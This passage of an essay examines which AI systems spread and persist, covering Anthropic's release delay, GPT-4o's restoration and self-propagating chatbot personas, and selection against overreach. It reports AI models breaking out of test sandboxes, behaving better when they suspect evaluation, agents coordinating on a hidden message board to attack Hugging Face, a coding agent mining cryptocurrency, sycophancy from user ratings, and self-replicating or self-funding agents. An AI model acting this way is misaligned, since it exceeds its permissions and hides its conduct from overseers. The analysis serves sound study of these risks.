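Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, which gives a rough upper limit on the cost of the delay. If all of that growth depended on new models, and the delay set it back by six weeks, revenue on any later date would be about 16% lower than it would have been. The real loss is probably much smaller, because Anthropic can keep winning customers with its existing models. Its share sale isn't evidence of how investors feel about restraint, since it took place eleven days before Amodei announced the delay.

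Repeated delays add up. Suppose rivals release a model every 26 weeks and a careful company takes 32. The careful company will be six weeks behind after one release, and after five years it will have released eight models to its rivals' ten.

The delay may do little to slow the field, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work both continue. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sees Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but thinks it doesn't go far enough.

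Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei would like a law that made every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put these waits into the AI Futures Project's model, where a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are longer than the waits, probably because a company has to wait again with each new model. They don't grow in proportion to the waits because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

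The mathematician Olle Häggström found the 14-day promise almost too weak to discuss. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Anthropic will produce six more generations of its Claude models once AI starts improving itself rapidly. Six 14-day waits would add up to a delay of only 84 days, even if research stopped completely during each one.

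Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland's main objection is that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China, so the two countries would have to agree on the slowdown. Both therefore accept that a company can hold back only as far as its nearest competitor allows, but they disagree about whether anyone can get that competitor to hold back too.

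OpenAI says it also wants to pace development, as Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models that predict text better than a set limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

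*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that such a limit would help but that companies could get round it. A model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text worse, yet it could still be extremely capable. Companies that trained such models to get round the limit would be acting like the American firms whose mergers stayed just below the reporting threshold.

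All this shows that competition hasn't yet made restraint impossible. But Anthropic slowed down while it was ahead in revenue and had plenty of cash, which is when restraint is easiest. A company losing customers and needing new funding would be a harder test.

### Who decides which models people copy

Developers still make the largest decisions about which AI systems multiply. They choose which model to build on, how many computers to give it and when to retire it. Customers influence these choices by paying for some models and not others. In its October prospectus, Anthropic reported 11,900 business customers spending more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025.

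Many business customers pay for each token, so they have some reason to dislike agents that use more computing power than a job requires. The developer's interests are mixed because it sells the tokens. A customer who can't tell whether a job needed a thousand tokens or ten thousand may keep paying for a wasteful agent, and the developer will count the revenue as a success.

People who download open-weight models have more freedom to change them. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg traced family trees among 1.86 million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Models in the same family resembled one another, so they inherit traits. But two models adapted from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent, as one would expect if people keep changing models in the same direction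 for the same reasons.

Laufer and colleagues also found that licences drifted from restrictive to permissive, often in breach of the original model's terms. A developer's restrictions can therefore be dropped within a generation or two of copying. The study relied on the models' descriptions and other metadata, so it couldn't show whether acquisitive behaviour passes from a model to its derivatives. Researchers could find out by running a sample of related models on the same tasks and measuring how much computing power or access each one takes.

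### GPT-4o and the personas its users spread

Users have occasionally persuaded a developer to bring back a model it had withdrawn. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, many under the slogan #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers, who could use it until February 2026. By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people.

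In a 2026 paper on the backlash, Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had become attached to it as a companion. Many were angriest that OpenAI had given them no choice.

GPT-4o's appeal had come partly from how OpenAI trained it. In April 2025, after people complained, the company withdrew an update that had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI's explanation, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, describes a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Early tests on users had looked good. Users' approval had therefore strengthened a trait that OpenAI didn't want.

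The campaign kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months, and OpenAI said that users' feedback had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so some of GPT-4o's manner may have carried over to later models. This is persistence without expansion, since GPT-4o took no money or computing power for itself. Its users organised the campaign, and there is no good evidence that the model did. OpenAI could still retire it when it chose to.

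Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) collects examples of personas that chatbots adopted after long conversations, mostly involving GPT-4o in the spring and summer of 2025. The chatbot would take on a name and a mystical way of talking, often about spirals and recursion, and claim to be conscious. Users then posted its writings online, including "seeds", which were prompts meant to produce a similar persona in another person's chatbot.

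Seeds can satisfy Lewontin's conditions for natural selection without any change to the model's weights, because seeds differ, more readers try some than others, and the personas they produce may write similar seeds. A persona that encourages its user to recruit others gains influence beyond what the conversation requires, so it fits the definition of an expansionist disposition better than GPT-4o's popularity does.

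The evidence is thin, though. Lopez could find only people who had posted in public, so personas that encouraged posting were bound to be overrepresented. The examples don't show how many users tried a seed without effect, or whether seeds spread because of their wording or because enthusiastic people promoted them. A better study would compare seeds that ask readers to spread them with otherwise similar seeds that don't, and count the recognisable descendants of each. Even a successful persona would still depend on people to copy it and on a developer to run the underlying model.

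### Overreach in tests and in training

Recent Claude models provide some evidence that developers can select against overreach if they can measure it. Anthropic tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Help Net Security, November 2026).

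A twelvefold fall is consistent with the developer favouring restraint in its models. It is unclear from the figures whether Anthropic chose among models or trained the behaviour away, but either would make later models less inclined to overreach.

However, models may behave better when they think someone is testing them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In the worst case, a model would behave perfectly whenever it had this thought. If it had the thought in 96% of the scenarios in Anthropic's test, an overall overreach rate of 3.1% would mean that it overreached in about 78% of the other scenarios.

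That extreme seems unlikely. A model can consider that something might be a test without believing it, and it can behave well for other reasons. Opus 5.5 also did almost as well as Mythos 5.2, although Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. If suspicion explained most of the improvement, the gap between the two would probably be larger. The results are therefore moderately good evidence of progress against this kind of overreach, but weaker evidence about behaviour outside tests.

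They also concern access more than acquisition. An agent that uses a forbidden password to finish its task has broken a rule, but it may stop once the task is done. The same distinction applies to the most serious incident of 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face in July. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

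This was harmful and involved unauthorized access, but wanting to know the scoring rules is different from wanting more resources. The number of participants isn't evidence of selection either, because agents that join an attack don't necessarily leave more successors than those that stay out. If a developer had then rewarded the resulting scores without noticing how the agents got them, selection or training might have made later models more likely to do the same, but in this case people noticed.

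A smaller incident comes closer to an AI acquiring resources. *Let It Flow*, a paper Alibaba researchers released at the end of 2025, describes the training of a coding agent called ROME. After security alerts, the researchers discovered that the agent had diverted some of its computing power to mining cryptocurrency, which none of its tasks required. They treated this as a side effect of training an agent to use tools freely, and added safety training in response.

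ROME's mining went beyond what its task required and used computing power that its developers wanted for training. It isn't clear that mining ever improved the agent's score, and if it didn't, training would not have reinforced it. One case can't establish a stable disposition, but it does show that an agent can acquire resources unasked during training and that ordinary monitoring of networks and bills can catch this behavior.

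### Agents that pay for their own computing

Uncontrolled selection would become much more plausible if agents could earn enough to keep themselves running. An agent with its own income might survive after its owner loses interest and stops paying for it. It would also depend less on human help, which can weaken selection for serving people in Lo and Zhao's model. Customers' payments would still reward the agent for serving them, however.

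The best-documented attempt is Spore.fun, which Botao Amber Hu and Helena Rong studied in *Spore in the Wild* (2025). Its agents controlled their own social media accounts and cryptocurrency wallets and ran on hardware designed to prevent outside interference. They issued tokens that people could buy. Agents that raised enough money could pay for computing and create offspring with altered traits, while unsuccessful ones were supposed to die out.

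This experiment is much closer to an open ecosystem than Pilgrim and colleagues' market is, but people still wrote the rules. The agents' income came mostly from people speculating on tokens, which favours agents that attract attention. An agent could succeed by being entertaining for a week, and its offspring could fail because the novelty had worn off. The experiment doesn't establish that agents inherited a tendency to acquire resources, or that agents with more of that tendency left more descendants.

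Conway Research released a more general version, called Automaton, in February 2026. The software gives an agent a wallet from which it pays for servers and for the AI model it runs on. The agent switches to cheaper operation when its funds run low and stops when they run out. The developers' description of what such an agent can do does not show that many of these agents earn more than they spend.

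Researchers at Fudan University reported in December 2024 that agents built on two open-weight models had replicated themselves in 50% and 90% of controlled trials. An agent that can copy itself still needs somewhere to run the copies and a way to pay for them.

An agent that has to pay for its own copies could spread quite slowly. Suppose it costs $10 a day to run, earns $11, and gives each new copy $300. It could afford one copy about every 300 days. An operator with investors' money could start a thousand copies of a rival agent in an afternoon, even if every one lost money. As long as funding on that scale continues, the preferences of investors, developers and customers will probably determine which agents become common, and self-supporting agents will have trouble competing with subsidised ones. An agent that stole computing power would not be limited by its earnings, so security may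 matter more for how fast agents spread than whether they can hold a wallet.
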